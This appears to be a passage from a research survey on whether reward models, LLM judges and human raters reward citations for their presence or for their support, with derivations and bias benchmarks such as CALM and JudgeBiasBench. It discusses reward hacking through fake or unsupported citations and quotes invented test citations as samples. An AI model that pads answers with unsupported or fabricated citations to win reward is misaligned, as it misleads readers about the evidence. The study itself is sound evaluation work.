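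The relevant links were also very different from the random ones. An answer about the moon might have a link about car repairs, and anyone who saw the address would know it was wrong. The irrelevant citations on Search Arena were harder to recognise because many were about roughly the right subject. People can therefore tell relevant links from random ones in one study and still fail to tell supporting pages from irrelevant ones in another.

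Participants checked few of the cited answers, but 83 of the 197 people who saw citations (42%) checked at least one. People who saw five links per answer were more likely to check than people who saw one. Those who checked trusted the answers less, though they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

### Why the votes differ

Expertise is the most obvious difference between the two sites, and it helps voters recognise misused papers. But experts can also reward large numbers of citations. *OmniScientist* (2025) analyses votes from ScienceArena, a separate platform despite its similar name, whose voters include invited PhD students and faculty members. In literature reviews, answers with more citations consistently scored higher, even when they discussed each reference only briefly, and they often beat answers that interpreted a few important works in depth. The platform's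 researchers attribute this to a visual impression of academic authority.

This observation is descriptive, without a regression, and does not distinguish good citations from bad ones. A literature review is also supposed to cover the literature. In one of the published examples, the losing answer had only five citations, and a voter who cared a great deal about support could reasonably find that too few. Still, the result suggests that scientific training alone does not remove the appeal of a long reference list.

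The effort of checking sources may help explain the conflict. Access to them does not, because voters on both sites could open what the answers cited. Search Arena answers contained around six citations on average, so checking both answers would mean opening about a dozen pages. Most people who ask for a laptop recommendation will not do that. A researcher who has already read a cited paper can check the claim from memory in seconds. If this explanation is right, expertise matters mainly because it makes checking faster, and experts should do no better than anyone else with papers they haven't read. This is an inference, because the votes don't record who opened or remembered which source.

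The way citations look is a less likely explanation. SciArena shows authors and years, which an expert can recognise, unlike a bare number. But Search Arena randomly displayed answers in either a standard citation style or the model provider's original style, and Miroyan and colleagues found that the style did not significantly affect votes.

The type of question doesn't seem to explain the difference either. On Search Arena, the number of citations mattered most for requests for analysis and had no significant effect on requests for practical guidance, such as how to fix a fault. SciArena's questions are closer to analysis. Roughly a quarter concern the state of the art in a field, and nearly another quarter concern its challenges and limitations. If the type of question explained the difference, the number of citations should matter more on SciArena than on Search Arena, but it matters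 much less.

People want citations more for some subjects than for others. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) gave 402 people pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which sentence in each pair should have a citation. People chose medical sentences most often, including in 76% of comparisons with vaguely worded sentences. They also tended to choose sentences containing numbers. The value people place on having a citation may therefore vary a good deal between datasets. However, participants judged only the need for a citation, so the results don't show whether they would have preferred a source that supported the claim over one that didn't.

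A stronger explanation is that the two sites were designed differently. On Search Arena, each system ran its own searches, so an answer with more citations could also have better information. On SciArena, a single retrieval system gave both models the same passages, up to 30 from scientific papers, so neither could win by searching more thoroughly. Zhao and colleagues also removed decorative formatting and put the citations into a common style. These choices eliminate some of the reasons a heavily cited answer might be better, which is consistent with SciArena's much smaller coefficient for the number of citations (0.039, against 0.209 on Search Arena).

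The shared passages may also make bad citations more informative. When both models are given the same relevant papers, a citation that does not fit its claim suggests that the model misread something. On the open web, it may only mean that the model retrieved many pages and attached some of them loosely. A bad citation would then indicate a poor answer on SciArena but a well-researched one on Search Arena, even if voters on both sites ignored the citations. This could produce opposite signs without any difference in how carefully people check.

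The sites differ in all these respects at once, so their votes can't be used to determine how much each one contributes. An experiment could separate them by giving experts and non-experts the same pairs of answers, randomly replacing supporting sources with plausible but unsupportive ones, and recording which sources people open. For now, the main evidence that people reward support comes from researchers judging scientific answers built from a shared set of papers, and it is only correlational. For the general public judging answers from the open web, the votes and the trust experiments both suggest that people reward the presence of citations. Any additional reward for support is probably modest, since the Search Arena votes are consistent with a coefficient of about 0.2 at most.

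## How a reward model inherits the blind spot

A reward model can reward unsupported citations even when training works as intended. Its scores reproduce how often people chose one kind of answer over another, and those rates depend on how often people checked the sources. A small calculation shows how often people must check before a useless citation stops raising an answer's score.

### From checking rates to scores

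Suppose the raters who compare answers check the sources in a share c of pairs and judge the rest by how the answers look. Suppose also that the reward model receives the text of every cited page, which gives it the best chance of rewarding supported claims.

Take two answers about George Harrison's age that look equally good, one citing the encyclopedia entry and the other citing the album review that never mentions his age. Raters who check choose the supported answer. The rest have nothing to go on and choose it half the time, so

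P(supported answer wins) = c + (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2.

If one kind of answer beats another in a share p of comparisons and d is the difference between their scores, the average loss is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)). This is smallest when σ(d) = p, which means that d = ln(p/(1 − p)). Putting in the win rate above gives

support effect = ln((1 + c)/(1 − c)).

Participants in the trust experiment by Ding and colleagues checked about 10% of the answers with citations. At that rate (c = 0.1), the supported answer wins 55% of the time, and the support effect is 0.20.

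Suppose that raters who don't check citations prefer the answer citing the album review to an answer with no citation 65% of the time, and that raters who check always reject it. The answer with the unsupported citation then wins 0.65(1 − c) of its comparisons. At c = 0.1 that is 58.5%, which gives a presence effect of 0.34. The citation no longer gives an advantage once this share falls to one half, at c = 1 − 0.5/0.65, or about 23%.

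| Share of pairs checked | Supported beats unsupported | Support effect | Unsupported beats uncited | Presence effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.20 | 58.5% | 0.34 |
| 23% | 61.5% | 0.47 | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 75% | 1.10 | 32.5% | −0.73 |

If raters checked the citations in one pair in five, a response with a useless citation would still beat one with no citation 52% of the time, so the reward model would learn to score it higher.

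The two effects don't quite fit a single set of scores. At c = 0.1, a supported answer beats an uncited one 68.5% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.78, but the two effects, 0.34 and 0.20, add up to only 0.54. The Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer one score whatever it is compared with, so the trained scores can't match all three preference rates exactly. With equal numbers of all three kinds of pair, the best fit has a presence effect of about 0.42 and a support effect of about 0.27. The learned effects therefore depend on the mix of pairs as well as on the raters.

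Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't change any of these values. The 95% confidence interval for the presence effect runs from about 0.22 to 0.47 with 1,000 comparisons between unsupported and uncited answers, and from 0.33 to 0.36 with 100,000. The larger dataset gives developers a more precise estimate of an effect they would prefer to be zero or negative. More data does help detect a very small support effect. If raters checked only 1% of pairs, it would take nearly 40,000 comparisons of supported with unsupported answers to distinguish the effect from zero.

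Experiments on simulated robots show a similar limit. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), researchers trained reward models on 200 to 2,000 preference comparisons. Standard methods improved a little and then stalled. The researchers attribute this to extra samples reinforcing the models' reliance on irrelevant features. A method that also used people's stated reasons for their choices kept improving with more data.

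### What changes if the assumptions fail

The 23% threshold depends on how strongly raters who don't check citations prefer cited answers. If they choose the cited answer in a share v of comparisons, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2v), which is 9% for v = 0.55 and 33% for v = 0.75. A little checking might be enough among SciArena's researchers, who gave the number of citations almost no weight.

A rater who remembers what the source says counts as having checked it, so c is the share of pairs in which the rater knows whether the source supports the claim. The win rates don't depend on which raters do the checking. They are the same whether one rater in ten checks every pair or every rater checks one pair in ten, and a standard preference comparison doesn't record which happened.

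Raters who check can also make mistakes. If they misjudge support 20% of the time, the support effect at c = 0.1 falls from 0.20 to 0.12, the same as if c were 0.06 and they made no mistakes. The unsupported citation also wins some of the checked comparisons, and the threshold rises from 23% to 33%.

Unsupported answers might also look better than supported ones, because a writer not bound by a source can offer a more precise figure or a neater conclusion. If raters who don't check the sources choose the supported answer only 45% of the time, checking 9% of pairs only brings its win rate up to 50%. With less checking than that, the comparisons favor unsupported answers.

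The most doubtful assumption is that raters check all pairs equally often. People are more likely to open a source that looks wrong. Suppose they check 30% of pairs where the Harrison answer cites a guide to tuning a guitar, but only 5% of those where it cites the album review. The answer then beats an uncited one 45.5% of the time with the guitar guide and nearly 62% of the time with the album review. The reward model learns to penalise citations that look irrelevant and to reward plausible ones that don't support the claim. A test that used only obviously irrelevant citations would wrongly suggest that the model rewarded support.

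Finally, the calculation assumes that some pairs in the dataset differ in support. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) calls the features that vary between the two answers a dataset's *measurable preferences*. If both answers in every pair were equally well supported, even raters who read every source could not show through their choices that they value support.

### When citations go with quality

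Careful raters can still produce a reward model that pays for citations, because well-researched answers tend to have more of them. Suppose that raters care only about how well researched an answer is, and that the log-odds of their choice are a·Δq, where Δq is the difference in research quality between the two answers. Let Δz be the difference in the number of citations. If the better-researched answer always has proportionally more citations, the units can be chosen so that Δz = Δq in every pair. Then, for any number b,

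a·Δq = (a − b)·Δq + b·Δz.

A reward model with b = 0 ignores the number of citations, and one with b = a rewards only that number. Both predict every choice in the dataset equally well, so they have the same loss and the data can't determine b. They differ only on answers unlike those in the dataset, such as a poorly researched answer with many citations, whose score rises with b. Training may well settle on a high b because counting bracketed numbers is easier than judging research, but that is a guess about how neural networks learn and does not follow from the formula.

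*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that many reward functions explain the same preference data, whatever the sample size, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. The paper defines a feature as spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the answer's other features are fixed. The number of citations meets that definition under the raters' preferences assumed here.

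In real datasets, research quality and the number of citations are rarely perfectly correlated. When the correlation is strong but imperfect, more data can separate their effects, although slowly. In an ordinary linear regression with two features, a correlation of ρ multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.9, reaching the same precision as with uncorrelated features takes about five times as many comparisons.

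A reward model can learn the weights raters give to research quality and citation count only if it can observe both features. If it can't judge research quality, it gives part of that feature's weight to the number of citations. In a linear model with both features on a standard scale, the learned weight on citations is roughly b + aρ, where a is the raters' weight on research quality, b is their weight on citations, and ρ is the correlation between the two features. If raters give research quality a weight of 0.5 and citations none, and the correlation is 0.6, the reward model gives citations a weight of about 0.3. Training on more data of the same kind doesn't change that weight.

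On Search Arena, the public voting site, systems that scored higher also cited more sources on average, according to Miroyan and colleagues. Their regression separates each system's overall strength from the effect of its citations, but the standard reward-model loss does not. A reward model trained directly on the votes could therefore learn to reward citations partly for other qualities that made the stronger systems win, giving citations more weight than the regression does.

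Reward models may also respond to the style of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how closely reward scores tracked an answer's stylistic similarity to different models' writing. On average, this association accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in how reward models ranked answers, but with individual models it accounted for 4% to 16%. Citation habits could be part of such a style, but the measurement doesn't isolate them.

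Breaking a correlation requires different data. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) traces the problem to opportunistic collection, in which a user types a question and chooses between the two answers that come back. Its case study uses HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the original data, the type of prompt perfectly predicts whether the user's goal is helpfulness or harmlessness. The researchers compared this data with versions in which they weakened the link, up to fully random assignment. The equivalent for citations would be to vary their number randomly, regardless of how well researched the answers are.

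### When only the raters have the source

So far the reward model has received the cited pages. A standard one doesn't, and this changes what careful checking achieves.

Suppose that every rater reads every source and prefers the cited answer to an uncited one only when the source supports the claim. If a share s of the citations in the dataset are supporting, the cited answer wins a share s of its comparisons. A reward model that doesn't see the sources gives all citations that read alike the same advantage over no citation, ln(s/(1 − s)), whether or not the source supports the claim.

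If raters check every pair, the cited answer's reward advantage is 1.21 at the 77% rate of support that Onweller and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 4.5. If they checked only 10% of pairs and otherwise preferred citations 65% of the time, the cited answer would win about 66% of its comparisons and its advantage would be 0.67. More careful checking thus nearly doubles the reward for including a citation, because raters find that most citations support their claims. The reward model gives the same 1.21 to a made-up reference that reads like the others.

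With GPT-5.4's 48% rate of support, the same careful raters would produce a penalty of 0.08 for any citation, good or bad. Raters who checked 10% of pairs would still produce a reward of 0.55. Careful checking therefore only makes the score reflect the average reliability of citations when the developers collected the data. To pass on what raters learned about a particular citation, developers must include the source text, or a judgment based on it, in the reward model's input.

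### What reward models amplify

The calculations assume that a reward model reproduces the preferences in its data exactly, but in practice it can exaggerate some and miss others. The best-known example is an exaggerated preference for length. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which people chose the longer answer 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets, and reward models trained on those datasets turned this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score.

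In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) traced five features from training data to reward models: length, list formatting, technical jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared the preferences of four reward models with the majority choice of three people on 100 pairs per feature. All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork. Across the five features, the amount of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and clearly positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

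In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, where jargon was the main difference between the answers, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's in more than half of the cases, mostly because the models favored jargon and people didn't. A slight imbalance in the training data had become a strong bias toward jargon. One possible explanation is that jargon often accompanied real expertise in the training data, and the models learned to reward the jargon itself.

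List formatting had a larger imbalance in the training data, where people chose the formatted answer 65.5% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, reward models and people both favoured formatting even more strongly, at about the same rate. The rewritten pairs remove most of the other differences that affect choices in ordinary pairs, so comparing a reward model only with the imbalance in its training data can overstate amplification.

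Citations were not among the five features. Like jargon, they can signal expertise, but they are also useful to readers, so reward models may not exaggerate them to the same degree.

Movva and colleagues looked for features without choosing them in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks data down into a few readable features, on the differences between the answers in each of seven preference datasets. With about four active features per pair, such as using emojis or refusing a request, a simple regression achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. Because the features came from the answers' text alone, most of what a reward model can predict about people's choices on these datasets doesn't require access to any source. But the researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, and support for claims probably matters more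 on those.

Testing one feature at a time can also miss effects that depend on combinations of features. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) trained ten models on HH-RLHF and found that individual features such as length had weak effects alone, while combinations of them influenced the learned preferences. Similarly, a reward model might reward citations in a long scientific answer but not in a short one.

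The votes from Search Arena are public, so researchers could train a reward model on them and measure both effects directly. Such published measurements are hard to find. The closest substitute is a model that learned only from the appearance of citations.

### A preference model that sees only citations

Naboulsi (2026) built this model as part of a larger study of made-up references, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* It is a logistic regression on four features of an answer: the number of citations, how well they follow a standard format, how plausible the author names look, and how plausible the venues look. It has no information about whether a cited work exists.

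Naboulsi trained the regression on 14,400 answers from Tülu 3, a family of openly released language models. Half came from base models, which have only learned to predict text, and half from post-trained models, which developers have further trained to follow instructions and satisfy users. Naboulsi tested the regression on 3,600 pairs of answers from another family, OLMo 2. It scored the post-trained model's answer higher than the base model's in 85.8% of pairs. DeBERTa, a small language model trained for the same task, did so in 87.2%.

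Naboulsi mentions no human votes and doesn't explain how the training answers were labelled. The even split between base and post-trained text implies that the label was which kind of model had written the answer. If so, the regression learned to recognise post-trained writing from its citations, and the 85.8% measures how well it does so on another model family. The result is not very surprising, since the post-trained OLMo 2 model averaged 1.31 citations per answer and the base model only 0.09.

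Naboulsi concludes that the regression rewards the number of citations, not how plausible they look. In the planned comparison, which allowed the two answers' citation counts to differ by one, its preference for post-trained text was 78.8%. After seeing that this still included the very common contrast between one citation and none, Naboulsi added a comparison of answers with exactly the same number, and the preference fell to 51.5%. But 856 of these 904 pairs were ties, each counted as half a win. The base model cited something in only about 190 of its 3,600 answers, so at least 700 of the 904 pairs must have had no citations to compare. In the 48 pairs that were not ties, the regression scored the post-trained answer higher 38 times (79%), far more than chance would explain. This suggests that format or plausible names do matter when both answers have citations.

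The number of citations accounts for most of the overall preference because it is the main difference between the two kinds of text. Any reward that credits citations without checking them would favour the post-trained answers. The experiment can't show that a reward model learns to give that credit from human votes, because post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers before any preference training. More than half of OLMo 2's increase in citations came at that stage. Fitting the same four features to votes from Search Arena or SciArena, with "preferred by a person" as the label instead of "post-trained", would show how much people's votes favour appearance.

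## Tests that add a citation or a sign of authority

A tester doesn't need to see the training data of a reward model or an LLM judge to find out whether it favours citations. The usual method is a *perturbation test*, which changes one feature of an answer, holds the rest fixed and measures the change in score or verdict. The tester takes two answers to the same prompt, one of them known to be better, and adds a citation to the worse one. Suppose a judge prefers "25" to "24" as George Harrison's age, but switches to "24" once that answer cites a biography that doesn't exist. That citation can't support the claim, so the switch shows a presence effect.

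### From fake references to CALM

Researchers first ran these tests on LLM judges. Chen and colleagues (2024) found that made-up citations could disrupt the judges' accuracy, according to *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Ye and colleagues then included a similar test in CALM, a set of automated tests for 12 biases, and ran CALM on six language models.

The authority test in CALM uses 150 pairs of answers from preference datasets. A language model invents a source to fit an answer, using a template with an author, year, title and page number. In one example, the false claim that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 comes with a reference to page 143 of a made-up book on computational mathematics. The test measures the *robustness rate*, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the citation is added.

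The robustness rate counts a verdict that changes from wrong to right the same way as one that changes from right to wrong. It also counts changes that would have happened if the tester had repeated the original prompt. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured this second problem in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, when they reran most of CALM's tests on newer models. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 23% of its verdicts when they added a citation to the worse answer and about 11% when they repeated the original prompt, so only about 12 percentage points can be attributed to the citation.

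Lukassen and colleagues also found two faults in CALM's published data. The better answer always came first, so a judge that favoured the first answer would look accurate. Most of the invented citations seemed to belong to other questions, perhaps because they were mixed up after a model generated them. A citation on the wrong subject is easier to dismiss. For their own tests, Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the answers and generated new citations.

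### How JudgeBiasBench works

In JudgeBiasBench (March 2026), Zhou and colleagues extended the method to reward models. For each bias, they drew 500 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large collection of human preference comparisons. Except in the test for length bias, they used only pairs in which the worse answer was at most twice as long as the better one.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote both answers. For the authority test, it removed or weakened any signs of authority in the better answer and added some to the worse one, changing as little else as possible. If the better answer had signs of authority to begin with, the test therefore combines the effect of reducing them with the effect of adding them to the worse answer.

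Rewriting can accidentally turn the worse answer into the better one, so Zhou and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge each rewritten pair and discarded those where its choice differed from the original human choice. This left 380 of the 500 pairs in the authority test. Two PhD students also checked a sample of the finished benchmark. In all 12 authority pairs they examined, the rewriting had added the intended cue and the better answer was still better.

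Each judge evaluates the original pairs and the rewritten ones. The *flip rate*, which Zhou and colleagues call the bias sensitivity rate, is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong:

flip rate = (pairs judged correctly before and wrongly after) / (pairs judged correctly before).

If a judge gets 300 of the 380 original pairs right, and 15 of those 300 wrong after the rewriting, its flip rate is 5%.

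The table gives the flip rates, in per cent, for authority, length and attractive formatting. The specialised judges are language models trained specifically to evaluate answers.

| Model | Type | Authority | Length | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | Reward model | 3.5 | 12.5 | 22.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | Reward model | 3.6 | 15.5 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 6.3 | 38.2 | 35.2 |
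| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Reward model | 6.6 | 22.2 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 9.8 | 30.8 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 11.7 | 31.8 | 38.4 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | 12.4 | 21.4 | 50.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General LLM judge | 3.1 | 11.2 | 22.1 |
| o4-mini | General LLM judge | 5.6 | 30.5 | 13.7 |
| Kimi K2 | General LLM judge | 5.8 | 13.0 | 12.2 |
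| DeepSeek-R1 | General LLM judge | 10.6 | 22.5 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | General LLM judge | 12.9 | 41.2 | 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General LLM judge | 20.9 | 36.2 | 42.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General LLM judge | 28.2 | 66.0 | 41.1 |
| Selene 1 Mini | Specialised LLM judge | 21.6 | 23.9 | 47.9 |
| JudgeLM-7B | Specialised LLM judge | 28.9 | 59.1 | 35.9 |
| Auto-J-13B | Specialised LLM judge | 42.4 | 73.8 | 61.9 |
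| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | Specialised LLM judge | 62.5 | 51.2 | 53.2 |

Signs of authority changed fewer correct verdicts than length or formatting did for every reward model, and for every LLM judge except Prometheus. But the three tests use different answer pairs, and their cues differ in strength. A rewrite can make an answer much longer, while a sign of authority may add only a phrase. The table therefore doesn't show that a citation matters less than, say, an extra paragraph.

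The lowest flip rates are based on few changed verdicts. The Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2 judged about 311 of the 380 original authority pairs correctly and changed about 11 of those verdicts, giving a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 6% for its flip rate. The reward model built on the base version of Llama changed about 34 of its 290 correct verdicts, with an interval of 9% to 16%. These two models clearly differ, but the data can't reliably distinguish Skywork-Reward-V2 from the model built on the Instruct version of Llama, which has a flip rate of 6.3%.

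Accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't predict resistance to such cues. The Llama versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 and the Instruct reward model were about equally accurate on the original pairs (83%), but the Instruct model's flip rate across all the biases tested was about twice as high (23.3% against 11.4%). Zhou and colleagues credit Skywork's larger and better-filtered preference data. That is plausible, but the models may differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

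The filtering step probably makes the flip rates too low. In some of the 120 discarded authority pairs, the new citation may have changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's own judgment. Another judge would be most likely to fail on those same pairs. Without human checks, it is hard to avoid removing them, because an automatic filter can't easily tell whether a worse answer has improved or only looks better.

### Effects too small to change a verdict

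Adding a cue to the worse answer changes the verdict only if it raises that answer's score by more than the better answer's lead. In the earlier example with illustrative scores, citing a guide to tuning a guitar added 0.6 to the score of an answer about Harrison's age. That is enough to overcome a lead of 0.4 but not one of 2.0. A reward model could therefore have a flip rate of zero on pairs with a clear winner even if citations determine its verdict in every close comparison.

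Zhou and colleagues report how much the lead shrinks only for all the reward-model tests combined. With the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, the better answer's average lead fell by 0.61, from 9.15 to 8.54. That drop is small compared with the original lead, and 89% of the verdicts that had been correct stayed correct. But if two answers were otherwise equal, the Bradley–Terry formula would predict that the one with a 0.61 advantage wins 65% of the time.

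For the same model, the rewriting turned 288 correct verdicts into wrong ones but also 243 wrong verdicts into correct ones, so overall accuracy fell only from 83.0% to 81.5%. Some of its flips may therefore reflect incidental changes in wording rather than bias. For the reward model built on base Llama, 639 verdicts became wrong and 182 became correct, and accuracy fell from 79% to 64%, which is much stronger evidence of bias. Zhou and colleagues don't break these counts down by type of bias, so we can't tell how many of the authority flips are incidental.

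Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight *typed decision models*, which let them observe small effects more directly. These are mostly language models adapted to return a probability for each permitted option instead of writing text. In most of the tests, including the one that added a citation to the worse answer, the models reversed 30% of the verdicts to which they had given a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. On roughly a fifth of the prompts in the citation test, the typical model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10, a change that a flip rate doesn't count.

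Score shifts that never change a verdict in a perturbation test still matter in training, because training responds to the size of a reward and not just to which answer wins. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models that rank every pair identically can still produce different policies. If β, the weight of the drift penalty in RLHF, is 0.1 and a citation adds 0.3 to the score, the best policy multiplies the ratio of the cited version's probability to the uncited version's by about 20.

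### Searching for biases nobody listed

JudgeBiasBench and CALM can find only the biases their designers thought to include. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model to suggest what a particular reward model scores highly. This method examines the reward model itself, not the preference data that Movva and colleagues had searched for unexpected features.

The explainer receives two answers, labelled by which one the reward model scored higher, and proposes behaviours that might account for the difference, such as breaking a solution into ordered steps. Another language model then tests each proposal by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. He et al. use DPO to train the explainer to produce proposals that pass both tests rather than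 ones that don't.

This training helps, but many of the explanations still fail. For the reward model FsfairX, 48% of the best explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 36% of those from GPT-4o, which didn't have this training. Passing is also evidence only of an effect's direction. It doesn't show that the behaviour accounts for much of the original difference in score.

To look for biases, He and colleagues applied the explainer to 50 pairs of answers scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. After filtering and grouping the results, they identified six suspicious preferences:

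- padding that repeats the same content;
- polished or technical wording;
- restating the user's own details;
- mentioning extra uses or topics beyond the question;
- assertive wording;
- precise statements of uncertainty.

The last of these is the closest to a citation. In the example, a user asks what accuracy to expect from an updated model, and the prompt already gives a figure of around 70%. The altered answer repeats that figure and adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" that the result will stay close to it. Nothing in the prompt supports the added number, so, like a useless citation, it makes the answer look better founded without adding evidence.

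Citations themselves are not on the list, but that is weak evidence that RM-Mistral-7B ignores them. The method can detect a preference for a behaviour only if the two answers in some pairs differ in that behaviour. If citations differed in 2% of pairs, a sample of 50 would contain no such pair 36% of the time. A larger sample, or one drawn from questions that call for sources, would be a better test. *Automatically finding reward model biases* (2026) takes a related approach. He and colleagues describe it as using language models to repeatedly propose possible biases and check them.

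### When a citation counts against an answer

Adding an authority to the worse answer sometimes makes a judge more accurate. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compares two reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, with three ordinary language models. With the authority added, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 68% to 81% on Emerton-DPO, a dataset of paired answers. The model changed about 21% of its verdicts, so roughly 17% went from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong.

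Wang and colleagues suggest that an expert citation may prompt the model to check the answer more thoroughly. But the accuracy of GPT-4o, one of the ordinary models, rose just as much, from 66% to 80%, so extended reasoning can't be the whole explanation. On the three other preference datasets, average accuracy changed by no more than 2 points. A simpler possibility is that some judges penalize answers whose citations look unjustified, which makes the verdict more accurate by accident when the worse answer carries the citation.

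Adding a citation to the better answer can distinguish between the two explanations. More careful checking should still help the judge choose that answer, while distrust of the citation should make the judge choose it less often. Lukassen and colleagues tested this on CALM's 150 authority items by adding an invented book, web address or quotation to each answer in turn. The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer.

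| Judge | No citation | Citation on worse answer | Citation on better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 94% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 90% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 89% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 88% | 31% |
| Typed decision models (median) | 66% | 81% | 41% |

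Only GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the answer with the citation. All the other LLM judges marked it down, and the five from 2026 did so strongly enough to choose the worse answer about two times in three when the better one had the citation. This suggests that these judges marked answers down simply for having a citation, rather than after checking it carefully. It also suggests that better judgment contributed little to GPT-4o's gain in the earlier experiment.

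A test that adds citations only to the worse answer would miss this reaction. After such a change, GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong in just 6% of cases. It had been right in 59% of cases beforehand, so at most about 10% of its correct verdicts could have flipped. That low rate would suggest reasonable resistance to authority, even though the model's verdicts depended heavily on which answer had the citation. The same reaction might explain some of the low rates for LLM judges in JudgeBiasBench, but Zhou and colleagues did not test authority on the better answer. Lukassen and colleagues did not test reward models.

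Marking down an invented citation may be reasonable. One test question asks for the last step in a young bird's development. The invented quotation has Nelson Mandela saying in a 1994 interview that the bird leaves its nest, and praising this as a metaphor for independence. Including such a quotation makes an answer worse, even if the rest is correct. Quotations also lowered the typed decision models' probabilities more than books or web addresses did, as one would expect if implausible sources had the largest effect. Lukassen and colleagues note that only a test with real citations could show whether the judges are wrong to penalize them.

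False authority can sway judges, too. Wang and colleagues also gave their models factual questions with ten possible answers and cited an authority for a wrong one. Average accuracy fell by 14 points in mathematics, 16 in chemistry, 17 in history and 11 in psychology. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by only 3 points from 94% in mathematics, but by 17 points from 69% in history. In one chemistry question, it first reached the right answer, then switched to the cited one. Wang and colleagues conclude that these models defer to authority when they lack confidence. If so, a false citation is most likely to persuade a judge that is unsure of the answer and so most needs to read the source.

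A judge can do well on all of these tests without reading the cited sources. If the invented citation is on the worse answer, a judge that ignores citations, one that distrusts them all, and one that looks up each source and finds that it doesn't exist can all have a flip rate of zero. Only the third would give credit to a source that establishes the claim. The reward models in JudgeBiasBench receive only the prompt and the answer, so even Skywork-Reward-V2, with a flip rate of 3.5%, may have a support effect of zero.

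## Tests that keep the citation and change its support

To measure whether support affects a reward model's score, a tester has to change what the cited source contains and keep the answer's wording, length and number of citations the same. In the George Harrison example, page [1] would be the encyclopedia entry in one run and the album review in the other. Tests that add an invented authority to an answer can't provide this comparison, because no version of the answer has a source that supports the claim.

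It is hard to change the source without changing something else. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) describes a method that removes passages from a language model's input and measures how much less probable a fixed answer becomes. Removing a passage also shortens the input and moves the later text, and either change can affect the result. Replacing the passage with an irrelevant one of the same length avoids this problem. Replacing a named source causes a different problem, because the new title may look more or less convincing.

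### Four edits to a reference list

In each of the 169 ResearchQA pairs, Hou and colleagues picked one answer at random and edited its reference list, leaving the answer's text unchanged. They then measured how much less often their four LLM judges chose that answer, averaged over both orders of presentation.

Changing the publication years to future years, changing them to wrong past years, and shuffling the words in each title each lowered preference by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points, depending on the edit and the judge. The fourth edit, which swapped the web addresses among the references, was possible for 126 pairs. It lowered preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was statistically significant only for Gemma and Skywork.

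Many individual verdicts also changed. Hou and colleagues looked at answers that a judge had originally preferred in both orders. After they shuffled the titles, the judges chose the other answer in at least one order in 36% to 46% of these cases. With wrong past years, the figure was 37% to 67%.

The judges reacted strongly to small edits, but this doesn't show that they reward support. They could not open the cited papers, and a paper listed under the wrong year still supports the same claims. Swapping the addresses harms readers more, since they click on a reference and get a different paper. It had the smallest effect on the judges, which can't follow links and so had little chance of noticing.

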